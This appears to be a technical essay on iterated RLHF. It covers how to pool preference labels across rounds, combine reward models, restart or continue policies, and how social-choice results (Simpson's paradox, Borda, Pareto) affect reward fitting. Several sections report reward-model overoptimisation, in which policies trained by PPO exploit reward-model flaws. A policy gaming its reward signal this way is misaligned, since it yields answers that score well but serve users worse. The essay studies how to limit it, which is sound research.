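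### Why near-ties grew in Llama 2

Near-ties became more common in Llama 2's weekly batches, which could have happened without any change in the raters. A better policy writes fewer poor answers, so two answers to the same prompt are more often both good.

A change in the mix of clear pairs and near-ties can easily be mistaken for rater drift. Suppose raters give their usual answer 95 per cent of the time on clear pairs and 60 per cent on near-ties, so that repeat agreement is 90.5 per cent on clear pairs and 52 per cent on near-ties. If near-ties grow from 20 to 50 per cent of a round, overall repeat agreement on that round's new pairs falls from 83 to 71 per cent. A developer might conclude that the raters had become careless, although they judge each kind of pair exactly as before.

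A larger share of near-ties would also lower the measured accuracy of a reward model. Meta's helpfulness model was 80.7 per cent accurate on the clearest pairs and 54.7 per cent accurate on the closest. If a round held only these two kinds, raising the share of the closest pairs from 20 to 50 per cent would lower the model's overall accuracy from 75.5 to 67.7 per cent. Reporting results separately for each strength of preference helps prevent a change in the mix of pairs from being mistaken for a change in the raters.

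The strength ratings can drift too. Meta took on many more raters during the project, and newcomers may have been more cautious about calling an answer "significantly better". People who have read thousands of good answers may also need a larger difference before they call it significant. To test for this, later raters could have relabelled the first batch's pairs. If they had marked more near-ties than the original raters did, some of the growth in near-ties would have come from how raters used the scale; otherwise, it would have come from the answers.

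## Choosing which earlier rounds to train on

By the fourth or fifth round, a developer has several sets of labels, along with the reward models and policies from each round, and could use any of them in the next round's training. The old labels are for answers that the current policy may no longer produce, but the developer has already paid for them, and they may contain information that the newest labels lack.

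### Three decisions in every round

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, set out the whole cycle as one algorithm. Round k runs as follows:

1. The policy from round k − 1 writes two answers to each prompt, and a rater picks one.
2. The developer combines the labels from rounds 1 to k into a training set.
3. The developer trains a new reward model on that set, starting from the same base model every time.
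4. The developer combines the reward models from rounds 1 to k into one scoring function.
5. The developer chooses the weights from which the policy will start.
6. PPO trains the policy against the scoring function.

Steps 2, 4 and 5 each involve a choice.

| Step | Options |
|---|---|
| Labels | The latest round only; all rounds pooled; a sample of all rounds, with its size held fixed |
| Reward models | The latest only; the average of all their scores; the lowest of their scores; one model with the average of their weights |
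| Start of the policy | The last round's policy; the first fine-tuned policy, before any preference training; a point between the two |

Different ways of combining reward models can favour different answers. Suppose four reward models score one answer 3, 3, 3 and −1, and score another answer 1.5 each. The average favours the first answer, by 2 to 1.5, while the minimum favours the second, by 1.5 to −1. Taking the minimum guards against an answer that exploits a flaw in most of the models, but it also means that one bad model can give a good answer a low combined score. Since Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, the minimum also depends on each model's arbitrary zero point, so a developer should align the scores first. Both methods require running every reward model on every answer, whereas averaging the models' weights produces a single model that takes no more compute to run than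 the latest one.

For the policy's start, the in-between option is a formula applied to the weights:

new start = old start + η × (last policy − old start)

Each round restarts from the first fine-tuned policy when η = 0 and continues from the previous round's policy when η = 1. When η = 0.5, each round keeps half of the previous round's change.

### A test with a simulated rater

Wolf and colleagues tried these options on small open models, using a policy with 410 million parameters and reward models with 70 million or, in further runs, 160 million. A fixed reward model with 7 billion parameters took the place of human raters. In each of four rounds, it labelled answers to 1,000 instructions, and PPO then trained the policy for 6,000 steps. The fixed model also scored the policies' answers to 2,000 unseen instructions, and the researchers treated these scores as the true quality.

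After one round, the policy overoptimised so badly that its true score fell below zero once its KL divergence from the starting policy passed about 200. By the fourth round, every method of combining the labels kept the true score positive even at high divergence, as long as the policy was restarted each round. For most methods, the gains shrank after three rounds. Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds, whatever choices the researchers made.

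The averages also hid some errors among the highest-scoring answers, which PPO trains the policy to produce. To look for these errors, the researchers put both sets of scores on a common scale and compared their whole distributions. In every round, the distributions moved apart again once the policy had moved far enough, fastest in the first round. More rounds therefore widened the range in which the reward model was reliable, but a policy could still move outside it.

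### How much of the benefit of pooling comes from size

Pooling all rounds gave the best results, especially at divergences between 50 and 200, and it was already ahead in the second round. However, by round four the pooled set had grown to 4,000 labels, while the latest-only set and the fixed-size sample held 1,000 each. Each reward model was trained for five passes over its data in batches of 32, so the pooled one received about 625 updates and the others about 156.

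The fixed-size sample helps separate the effect of the labels' age from the effect of their quantity. In round four, it contained about 250 labels from each round, so it left out three-quarters of the newest labels. Training on it still worked slightly better than training on the latest round alone. That difference is weak evidence because the researchers ran the latest-only setting with four random seeds and the others with eight. Preventing the same prompt from appearing twice in the sample made little difference.

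Most of pooling's advantage therefore seems to come from having more labels. A developer who already owns the old labels still has a good reason to use them. But pooling's advantage doesn't show that an old label is as useful as a new one, because nobody compared 4,000 pooled labels with 4,000 fresh ones. A developer deciding how many labels to buy next would need that comparison.

The advantage might shrink for a company with a million labels, since a reward model trained on only 1,000 is short of data. Two older results suggest it wouldn't disappear. Bai and colleagues found that reward model accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of labels. If that holds, training on four equal rounds instead of one adds about the same amount of accuracy at any scale. Touvron and colleagues found that accuracy was still rising after Meta had collected more than a million comparisons.

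Pooling takes more computing. If six rounds are the same size, training a reward model on only the latest round each time processes six rounds' worth of labels in total, while training on the pool each time processes 21 (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6). Wolf and colleagues looked for a method that would match pooling with less computing, but none of the smaller datasets did.

### Combining old reward models

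With the smaller reward models, averaging neither the scores nor the weights did much better than using the latest reward model alone. Earlier work had found larger benefits from averaging weights, but those models were trained on similar data, whereas here each round's answers came from a different policy. A reward model from round one was trained on few answers like those from round four, so including its scores may add as much error as information.

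With larger reward models of 160 million parameters, both the average score and the lowest score improved substantially, and by the fourth round they nearly matched pooling. A bigger reward model may score unfamiliar answers more accurately, which would make the older models' scores more useful. Two sizes, both tiny by current standards, are too few to show whether the trend continues at larger sizes.

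A developer who still has the labels gains little from these methods, because pooling did at least as well and leaves only one reward model to run. They are more useful when only the reward models remain, for example because a contract or privacy rule required the labels to be deleted.

### Restarting or continuing the policy

Continuing from the last policy seems efficient because it keeps what earlier rounds achieved, but it also weakens the KL penalty. In the algebra behind DPO, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(score/β). If each of three rounds penalises only movement from its own starting policy, that multiplication happens three times. Even if the scores never change, the result is the same as one round with β cut to a third, so a developer who sets β to 0.1 has in effect used about 0.033.

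In the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, β was only 0.0001, so the penalty for a divergence of 200 was only 0.02 points and did little to constrain the policy. The policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round, and their average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that used the same kind of sampled labels but restarted each time improved in every round.

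Overoptimised policies are hard to repair partly because long training makes their answers more alike. PPO learns by comparing the scores of different answers, so it learns little if the policy keeps producing the same one.

Starting from a point between the two did better than continuing. Policies that began this way improved steadily on average, and more so with the larger reward model, but the runs that had overoptimised most strongly still didn't recover. Restarting was the most robust option throughout, but each round has to repeat earlier learning, which limits how much the policy can improve with a fixed amount of training.

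Bai and colleagues had also restarted, training a new reward model and a new policy in each round. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) describes a way to get some benefit from both restarting and continuing. In each round, the researchers sampled 32 answers per prompt, fine-tuned the current policy on 2,048 high-scoring ones, and continued from there, because they found this far more sample-efficient than always sampling from the starting model. They then fine-tuned the starting model on the best answers from the whole run. The continued policy is used only to produce good examples, so its accumulated faults can reach the final model only through them.

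### When raters change, old labels can mislead

In the tests by Wolf and colleagues, the simulated rater's standards never changed, so old labels could be less relevant than new ones but never out of date. Under those conditions, the main drawback of keeping old labels is the extra computing time. The experiments therefore can't show what a developer should do when raters or instructions have changed.

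Suppose raters choose the longer of two answers 60 per cent of the time in each of three rounds of equal size. The developer then tells them to reward brevity, and in the fourth round they choose the longer answer 40 per cent of the time.

| Training labels | Share favouring the longer answer | Score difference that the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Latest round | 40% | −0.41 |
| All four rounds | 55% | +0.20 |
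| Equal sample of all four | 55% | +0.20 |

A reward model that can't distinguish the rounds will score longer answers higher if it trains on the pool, although the current raters prefer shorter ones. PPO would then train the policy to write longer answers. The pool would reach an even split only after three full rounds under the new instructions. The fixed-size sample is no better, because it keeps the old rounds in the same proportion. One compromise is to give older rounds less weight.

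Most changes in labeling standards will affect only some of the labels. New instructions about length don't make an old label about a factual error less useful, so dropping every early round because one standard changed could waste a lot of good data.

### The mixture experiment with human raters

The best evidence from human raters is a 2022 test by Bai and colleagues, in which raters preferred a policy trained on an even mixture of labels from three stages to one trained on about as many labels from the earliest stage. The researchers' first comparison had favoured their final policies over earlier ones, but it was unfair because the final policies also had about 20 per cent more data and better training settings, including reward models that could process longer conversations. They therefore ran the controlled test, which removed those differences and used only helpfulness labels.

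That test answers a different question from the simulated one.

| Comparison | Number of labels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest stage against a mixture of three stages (human raters) | About 44,000 each | Mixture clearly better |
| Latest round against a sample of all rounds (simulated) | 1,000 each | Sample slightly better |
| Latest round against all rounds pooled (simulated) | 1,000 against 4,000 | Pool clearly better |

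In the human test, replacing about two-thirds of the old labels with newer ones helped. The test didn't include a policy trained only on the newest labels, so it can't show whether the remaining old labels helped or were merely harmless. Some of the gain may have come from better raters rather than newer answers.

The mixture also gave the newest labels more weight than simple pooling would have. The full dataset had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from the original model, 52,000 from rejection sampling and 22,000 from the retrained policies. Comparisons from the retrained policies therefore made up 19 per cent of the pool, but a third of the mixture. Nobody reported whether the even mixture would have outperformed a random sample of the same size from the pool.

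*Efficient Exploration at Scale* reports a much larger benefit from keeping labels current. Researchers at Google DeepMind updated the reward model and the policy continually as labels arrived, and matched conventional training on 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000. But their method also modelled the reward model's uncertainty and used it to choose informative comparisons, so fresh labels account for only part of the gain. The raters were also simulated. The researchers further estimate, by extrapolation, that a million labels could match a billion.

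### Why reward models and DPO may need different labels

According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta ran six rounds. In each round, it trained the reward model on all the preference data available at the time, but trained the policy with DPO on only the latest batches. The stated reason was that recent labels compare answers from the best models of earlier rounds, which are closer to what the policy in training would write.

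A reward model has to score whatever the policy produces, and old labels help it give low scores to bad answers that later policies have stopped writing. Suppose the first policy sometimes insulted users, and raters always rejected the insults. By round five, neither answer in any pair is insulting, so the latest labels don't show that raters reject insults. A reward model trained only on those labels might give a rude answer a high score, and PPO might then train the policy to write rude answers.

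DPO uses the pairs differently. It raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of

β × (1 − P(chosen over rejected))

This weight doesn't depend on how likely the policy is to write either answer. An old pair can therefore influence training as strongly as a new one, even if the policy now almost never writes answers like those in the pair. If it writes such answers once in a million replies, raising their log-probability by 4 makes them about 55 times as likely, which is still only 55 in a million. Users get almost no benefit, but the update may have side effects on other answers. With a reward model and PPO, the policy trains on its own current answers, and old labels affect it only by improving the reward model's scores.

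Old labels still influenced Llama 3's policies through the reward model. Before DPO, Meta fine-tuned the model on answers that the reward model had picked, typically from 10 to 30 candidates per prompt. The candidates usually came from the best policy of the previous round. A label from round one could therefore affect the policy in round six, even though the old pair was absent from the DPO data.

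"Latest" may also have meant a different period for each skill. Meta describes its DPO data as the latest batches from various capabilities. General English made up 82 per cent of Meta's comparisons, while coding made up 7 per cent, reasoning and tools 6 per cent, and other languages 5 per cent. A strict cut-off by date could leave a small category with hardly any labels in some rounds. Taking the newest batch from each category avoids that.

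A reward model can probably learn from comparisons of an earlier policy's answers, since there is some support for training on even more distant data. For Llama 2, Touvron and colleagues had about 1.5 million public comparisons alongside Meta's own 1.4 million. The public ones concerned other models' answers or, in some cases, posts from online forums. The researchers saw no harm from including the public comparisons and kept some in the final mix, partly because the variety might make the reward model harder to exploit.

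The evidence for restricting DPO to recent labels is weaker. Meta published no comparison between DPO on the latest batches and DPO on all of them. The argument from the DPO formula is plausible, but it doesn't show how quickly a preference pair loses its value. A developer that collects few labels per round might lose more by training on too few labels than by including old ones.

### How Llama 2 lost and regained rhyme

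Using only recent data can also make a model lose skills. Up to the third version of Llama 2's chat model, Touvron and colleagues fine-tuned each version only on high-scoring answers from the version before it. The models kept improving overall, but the third was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming lines. From then on, the researchers also included the best answers from all earlier versions, which they say fixed the problem.

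The training data probably caused this loss, although people often describe such losses as forgetting. Each new version started again from the base model, so training the third version did not overwrite the second version's weights. The third version learned from the second version's answers, and if few of those rhymed well, it had few good rhymes to learn from. Restarting the policy, which worked well in the simulated test, does not prevent this.

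Meta restored answers written by earlier models, not old preference labels. The policy can learn to write good poems by imitating old answers, whereas the reward model uses old labels to learn which of two poems is better. A developer should therefore keep the best answers from every round as well as the labels.

The evidence is informal. The researchers noticed the loss by reading poems and published no figures for the loss or the recovery. Somebody happened to look at rhyme, and other skills could have disappeared unnoticed.

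A newer result seems at first to point the other way. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on several tasks and model families, and found that reinforcement learning did well on the new task while losing much less of the model's earlier abilities. It attributed this mainly to on-policy data, meaning answers that the model in training has just written itself. Roughly current answers, such as those sampled at the start of each pass through the data, could provide much of the benefit.

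The two findings are compatible. Training a model on its own answers changes it less, so it tends to keep its skills, but those answers can't restore a skill the model has already lost. Current answers are therefore the better choice for most of the policy's training, with some old ones added for skills that have weakened.

### Merging policies across DPO rounds

A developer can also carry earlier rounds forward through the policy's weights. DPO measures every change against a reference policy, π₀ in the formula. In repeated DPO, developers often replace this reference with the previous round's policy, which weakens the KL constraint from round to round, as also happens when PPO continues from the previous policy. If the previous policy learned something wrong, the next round also starts from that error.

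Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, replace the reference with a weighted average of all the policies so far:

reference weights = α₀ × θ₀ + α₁ × θ₁ + … + αₜ × θₜ

Here θ₀ to θₜ are the weights of the successive policies, and the shares α add up to one. The method freezes the policies and learns only the shares, so that the merged model favours the answers that won their comparisons. A further term encourages more even shares. Without it, a single policy received a share of nearly one, and the final win rate was 63.0 per cent instead of 68.4.

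The researchers tested the method on a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, a reward model with 13 billion parameters labelled new answers, and the researchers reversed a fixed share of the labels, chosen at random. GPT-4.1-nano then judged how often the policy's answers beat those of the first fine-tuned model.

| Labels reversed | Both methods, round 1 | Plain repeated DPO, round 3 | Merged reference, round 3 |
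|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 63.9% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 59.7% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 53.2% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 42.8% | 46.4% |

With 10 per cent of the labels reversed, plain DPO peaked at 61.5 per cent in round two and then declined, while the merged version kept improving. Fu and Xue attribute the difference to errors that build up in the reference. Errors from reversed labels can't be the whole explanation, because merging gained 6.9 points even when no labels were reversed. A reference closer to the starting policy may limit overoptimisation, whatever its cause.

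Simpler methods achieved part of the gain. A plain average of the policies reached 63.7 per cent, and rDPO, an existing method that adjusts the loss for reversed labels, reached 65.9. Merging also didn't help when half of the labels were reversed, because they then carried no information about which answer was better. Neither method improved on the starting model in that case.

Random reversals are also an easier problem than changing raters because they cancel out over many labels, while a new standard moves many labels in the same direction. After such a change, an average of old and new policies would preserve some of the old standard, which could help or hurt. Meta also averaged models for Llama 3, but they came from experiments with different data or settings at the same stage of training, so this is not evidence for averaging across rounds.

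### Learning new preferences without losing old ones

If a developer continues from the last policy and trains only on new labels, the policy may lose preferences it learned earlier. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) measured this by using DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on one goal and then on another. They counted how often the policy had shifted towards the chosen answer, compared with the original model. A model that had learned nothing would score 50 per cent.

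When policies trained on new labels, their losses on earlier objectives varied widely. A policy trained on helpfulness labels from Anthropic's 2022 data scored 66.1 per cent on helpfulness, but further training on harmlessness labels reduced this to 55.4 per cent, erasing about two-thirds of its gain. A policy that had learned to prefer more detailed answers fell only from 86.1 to 80.1 per cent when it then trained on coherence. On another safety dataset, where the harmlessness labels gave a much stronger signal, harmlessness stayed at about 96 per cent after helpfulness training.

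Contradictory labels did not cause the largest of these losses. In the Anthropic data, the researchers found no pair that appeared in both sets with opposite labels, and fewer than 1 per cent of the prompts overlapped. They also found that each update in the second stage was nearly at right angles to the direction that would have improved the first goal, so the new training did not directly oppose the old. The weights apparently drifted in ways that affected the earlier preference indirectly, though the researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

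A policy trained on June's labels can do worse on March's even when the two sets are perfectly consistent, so the developer can't conclude from the drop alone that the raters changed their minds. The developer also can't predict the drop by checking the labels for contradictions, and so has to test each new policy on labels held back from every earlier round.

Bhandari and colleagues studied two stages with different goals. Successive rounds of the same project usually have more in common, so forgetting may be milder there. They also scored fixed pairs of answers rather than text the policy wrote, so a fall in the score doesn't show how different the policy would seem to a user. Because each second stage contained only new labels, the study doesn't show how many old labels a developer would have to mix in to prevent forgetting.

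Some methods try to protect the old preferences by limiting what new training can change. *FLoRA* (2025) does this for reward models in robotics, where people compare short clips of a robot's movements. It uses low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a correction of rank 8 has 65,536 adjustable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the layer itself. *FLoRA* reports that the reward model adapted to new preferences without forgetting the original task.

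Bhandari and colleagues also trained only a small correction, using low-rank adaptation, but their policies still lost earlier preferences. The second stage continued to train the same correction, so the new labels could undo what it had learned in the first. A developer could instead save a separate correction after each round and undo a bad round by returning to an earlier one, but would still need old labels to find out that the round was bad.

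## Whether the order and grouping of rounds change the result

Two developers with the same labels can rank the same answers differently if one trains on the rounds in sequence and the other pools them. Developers whose raters have identical preferences can also get different rankings if their policies generated different answers for the raters to compare. Examples with only two or three answers can show both effects.

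### Elo ratings and training in sequence

Chess federations rate players with the Elo system, and some researchers use it to rank language models from pairwise comparisons. Before each comparison, the ratings R give A an expected result:

expected result for A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

Afterwards, A's rating changes by

K × (actual result − expected result)

where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and K sets how far one comparison can move a rating. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

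Suppose A and B both start with an Elo rating of 1500 and K is 32. If A wins the first comparison, it rises to 1516 and B falls to 1484. A is now the favourite, with an expected result of 0.546, so losing the second comparison lowers its rating by 17.5 points to 1498.5. If A loses first and then wins, it finishes at 1501.5. A Bradley–Terry fit to the same two comparisons gives a tie either way, because it uses only the number of wins. *SciArena* (2025), which ranks models on questions about scientific literature, uses a Bradley–Terry fit instead of running Elo updates for this reason.

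A gap of 3 points is tiny, but the effect is larger when results change between rounds. Suppose raters compare A and B 100 times in each of two rounds, choosing A 60 times in the first and 40 times in the second. The Bradley–Terry fit is again a tie. The Elo ratings will put B ahead by about 70 points, or A ahead by the same amount if the rounds are reversed, though the last few results could shift either figure by about another 70 points. When two ratings are close and K is 32, each new comparison of the pair reduces the influence of earlier ones by about 9 per cent. A result loses half its influence after about seven more comparisons, so the first round has almost no influence by the end of the second.

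*PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of model evaluation in many languages, explains why counting recent results more heavily suits chess better than language models. A chess player's recent games are a better guide to their current skill, but a language model with fixed weights doesn't improve or decline between comparisons. *Elo Uncovered* (2023) tests how much order matters by shuffling the same 1,000 results many times, recalculating the ratings from the same starting point after each shuffle, and averaging the ratings.

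Training a reward model on one round after another has the same weakness, because an Elo update is a small training step. It changes the two ratings in the direction that lowers the Bradley–Terry loss on the latest comparison, with K as the step size. A network trained on round one and then only on round two also starts each step from where the last one ended, and nothing in the new labels pulls it back towards the old ones. It will mostly follow round two if it trains on that round for long enough, and otherwise it will finish somewhere in between. Every step in a network also changes the scores of other answers, which is how Bhandari and colleagues' policies could lose an earlier preference without being trained on any label that contradicted it.

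Shuffling all the labels together and starting from the same base model, as Wolf and colleagues did, removes most of the result's dependence on the order of rounds. Order still affects which labels exist, because the policy trained on round one generates the answers that raters compare in round two. If the first raters had favoured brevity, the second group would have compared different answers.

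### When pooling reverses the result of both rounds

Suppose raters compare answers A and B only with a third answer, C, and never with each other.

| | A preferred to C | B preferred to C | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 9 of 10 (90%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | A |
| Round 2 | 40 of 100 (40%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | A |
| Both rounds pooled | 49 of 110 (44.5%) | 83 of 110 (75.5%) | B |
| Each pair weighted equally in each round | 65% | 55% | A |

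A scores higher than B in each round, by 0.81 in round one and 0.44 in round two, but B scores 1.34 higher than A when the rounds are pooled. The pooled fit therefore predicts that raters would prefer B to A 79 per cent of the time. The scores are easy to check because the Bradley–Terry fit exactly reproduces an answer's win rate when raters have compared it with only one other.

Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Both A and B did much better against C in round one than in round two, perhaps because new instructions made raters like C more. Most of B's comparisons came from the first round and most of A's from the second, so in the pooled fit a difference in timing looks like a difference in quality. The reversal happens only if both the judgements and the mix of pairs change between rounds. If raters had judged the same way throughout, the uneven numbers would only have made some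 estimates noisier.

The developer can restore A's lead by dividing each label's weight by the number of labels for that pair in that round. A's win rate against C is then the plain average of 90 and 40 per cent, which is 65 per cent, and B's is the average of 80 and 30, which is 55. But this gives a group of ten labels as much influence as a group of a hundred. The 10-point lead has a standard error of about 9 points, so the developer can't be confident that A is better. With ten times as many labels for every pair in every round, the standard error would be about 3 points and the lead would be convincing.

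In voting theory, the property that fails here is called reinforcement. If two separate groups of voters each choose the same winner, the combined group should choose that winner too. H. Peyton Young showed in 1975 that, among rules that treat all voters alike and all candidates alike, essentially only those that award points for each position on a ballot have this property.

Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020), in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, studied a version of the property, which they call separability, for rankings fitted to comparisons. They proved that Bradley–Terry fits and a wide class of similar models lack it, and they don't consider their counterexamples pathological. They also proved that one more label for A over B can never lower A's score or raise B's relative to any other answer. A developer can therefore rely on the direction of each label's effect,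 even though the combined result depends on how the comparisons are distributed.

Real rounds are rarely balanced; Meta's batches for Llama 2, for example, were unbalanced. A project like that wouldn't keep comparing the same three answers, but it could keep comparing the same three kinds of answer. If A stands for a brief answer, B for a long one and C for a refusal, a developer could easily have compared long answers with refusals mainly in the early rounds and made most comparisons involving brief answers in the later rounds.

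### When the policy stops writing one of the answers

A ranking can also change when no rater has changed their mind. Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. If raters compare every pair equally often, the labels look like this:

| Pair | Share preferring the first answer |
|---|---|
| A or B | 60% |
| A or C | 60% |
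| B or C | 100% |

A majority prefers A to each of the other answers, yet the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first. Its scores are 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. These scores imply that raters prefer B to A 58 per cent of the time, but 60 per cent prefer A. No set of scores can match all three percentages, and fitting the other two pairs more closely makes the fit less accurate for A and B.

Suppose the policy improves and stops writing C. Only the comparisons between A and B remain, so A leads by 0.41. A developer who saw the preferred answer switch from B to A might reasonably conclude that the raters' preferences had changed.

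A can overtake B before C disappears. If raters compare A and B with C equally often, A leads once comparisons between A and B make up more than half of the labels. If the policy also writes A and B equally often and the developer draws the two answers in each pair independently, this happens when C falls below 20 per cent of answers. Pooling the rounds delays the change. If round one has 100 labels for each of the three pairs and round two has 100 labels for A against B, the pooled fit gives A and B the same score.

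Economists call the condition that fails here the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings can meet this condition together with a few other reasonable ones.

Letting C influence the choice between A and B can be reasonable, because the 40 per cent who rank A below C may dislike A strongly, while the 60 per cent may barely care whether they get A or B. Suppose the larger group values A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0, and the smaller group values them at 0, 10 and 5. B then averages 9.4 and A averages 6. But if the larger group's values are 10, 2 and 1 and the smaller group's are 8, 10 and 9, A averages 9.2 and B averages 5.2. Both groups give the same rankings in each case, so their choices alone can't show which answer is better on average.

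### Why the fit follows the Borda count

A result in Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), *Distributional Preference Learning*, explains why B won. They proved that a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting method that can be written as

Borda count of an answer = its average chance of beating the other answers

In the example, B's average is 70 per cent (40 against A and 100 against C), A's is 60 and C's is 20.

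The theorem holds because minimizing the training loss makes each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. If every answer has faced the same opponents equally often, a higher score always means more predicted wins, so the answer with the most actual wins has the highest score. The theorem assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a separate, unrestricted score for every answer. The fit must also include a small penalty on large scores, so that an answer that always wins still gets a finite score.

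Pooling satisfies reinforcement if, within each round, the developer compares every pair equally often. Each round's ranking then follows its win totals, so an answer with more wins than another in both rounds also has more wins in the pool. Reinforcement can fail when the developer compares some pairs more in one round than in another, as in the example of A and B against C.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater was, which instructions they had, or even the month. They proved that if hidden context spreads out the value of every answer in the same way, the reward model's ranking usually matches the answers' average values, but otherwise it may not. In their hypothetical example, a chatbot advises high school students on paying for college, and most of its users come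 from well-off families. These users mildly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, while a minority needs the information badly. Training on everyone's choices teaches the chatbot to leave out the grant.

The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. In the three-answer example, if the 60 per cent who want A pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40 per cent, C's would rise to 50, and A would win with 60. Paid raters seldom have a stake in the result, but an organised group of users might.

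The researchers also tested the effect of pooling labels collected under different instructions. They trained three reward models on Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness and harmlessness labels. They then measured how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into giving harmful answers.

| Training labels | Harmful answer scored higher | Helpfulness choices predicted correctly |
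|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model was worse at judging helpfulness than the model trained only on helpfulness labels, and it preferred harmful answers far more often than the model trained only on harmlessness labels. This is good evidence that pooling two standards produces a compromise that matches neither set of instructions. It is weaker evidence for the Borda theorem, because the labels did not cover every pair equally and the networks did not fit a separate score to each answer. In a small simulation that came much closer to the theorem's conditions, the learned scores closely matched the Borda count.

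### A unanimous preference that training reverses

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, asked whether reward models meet two basic standards from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires that if every rater prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires the reward model to produce the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the model can produce it. The Bradley–Terry fit in the three-answer example fails the second standard because the ranking A, B, C agrees with the majority on every pair, but the fit doesn't produce it.

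Unlike Siththaranjan and colleagues, who let each answer's score vary freely, they assume that the score is a weighted sum of the answer's features. They prove that under this assumption the Bradley–Terry loss fails both standards, as does essentially any convex loss that could replace it.

A version of their construction with illustrative features shows how an option that every rater prefers can lose. Two-thirds of raters value length and accuracy equally, and a third care only about brevity.

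| Answer | Length | Accuracy | Two-thirds of raters | One-third of raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 2 | 1 | Best | Worst |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | Middle | Middle |
| Short | 0 | 0 | Worst | Best |

If raters compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are evenly spaced, at 0.94, 0.47 and 0. Length is evenly spaced too, so a weight of 0.47 on length and zero on accuracy reproduces these scores. We can then add a near-copy of each answer, with the copy of the short answer slightly shorter (−0.01) and slightly more accurate (0.02). Every rater prefers this copy to the original, because the first group values the added accuracy more than the lost length and the second group likes shorter answers. But the reward model scores the copy lower than the original, because the weight on accuracy is still close to zero. The unanimous pair moves the weights in the right direction, but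 only slightly, because its two answers are nearly the same and the other pairs affect the loss far more.

This failure depends on the reward model being too simple. Noothigattu and colleagues found that a fit does respect unanimous preferences when each answer's score can be set freely. But Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, proved that Pareto optimality can still fail if the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or comes from a small neural network with one hidden layer and a limit on the size of its weights. Their polynomial counterexample needs d(d + 1) + 2 answers for degree d, which is 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. A more flexible model can handle any particular counterexample, but there will be a larger one on which it fails.

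Hollender and Kraiczy also found that a better choice of comparisons can restore Pareto optimality for a weighted-sum model. This happens, under certain further assumptions, if the differences between paired answers are all the same size and point in all directions equally often. Developers can't meet these idealised conditions exactly, and majority consistency can still fail under them. But the result is a reason to check which pairs a round contains before replacing the training loss.

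Ge and colleagues proposed a different remedy, based on the Copeland rule, which scores each answer by the number of other answers it beats by majority vote. The method fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers only the answers that some set of feature weights could put there without reversing a unanimous preference, and it picks the one with the highest Copeland score. This satisfies both standards. The method requires the majority's choice on every pair, or a good estimate of it, and a developer with only one label per pair has neither. The researchers present their work as theory and don't claim the method would outperform current training.

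Ge and colleagues show that the Copeland method lacks separability, so it doesn't solve the grouping problem either. In the pooled example with A and B against C, B beats C and C beats A, so A comes last. Ge and colleagues also adapted the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that disagrees with the fewest votes. The rule keeps separability but no longer respects unanimous preferences once scores must be weighted sums.

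*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports an algorithm that violates the two standards less often than a Bradley–Terry fit on synthetic and real preference data. It also works when raters have compared only some of the pairs. The algorithm handles only reward models that are weighted sums of features. The paper leaves to future work extending it to other reward models and making it efficient for large numbers of answers.

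Hundreds of raters rarely all agree, so violations of Pareto optimality may matter little for ordinary preference labels. They are more worrying when a developer combines a few written principles, as in Constitutional AI. A reward model could then give a higher score to an answer that is both less helpful and more harmful than the alternative.

### How far the result can fall short

Breaking a voting standard may cost users almost nothing, or it may cost them a great deal. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured the cost with a ratio called distortion:

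distortion = best achievable average value / average value that the trained policy achieves

The analysis takes the worst case over all possible groups of users. Each user values every answer between 0 and 1 and chooses between two answers by the Bradley–Terry formula. The difference in value is multiplied by k, which measures how reliably choices follow values. For example, k is 4.6 if a user would choose the worst possible answer over the best possible one only 1 per cent of the time.

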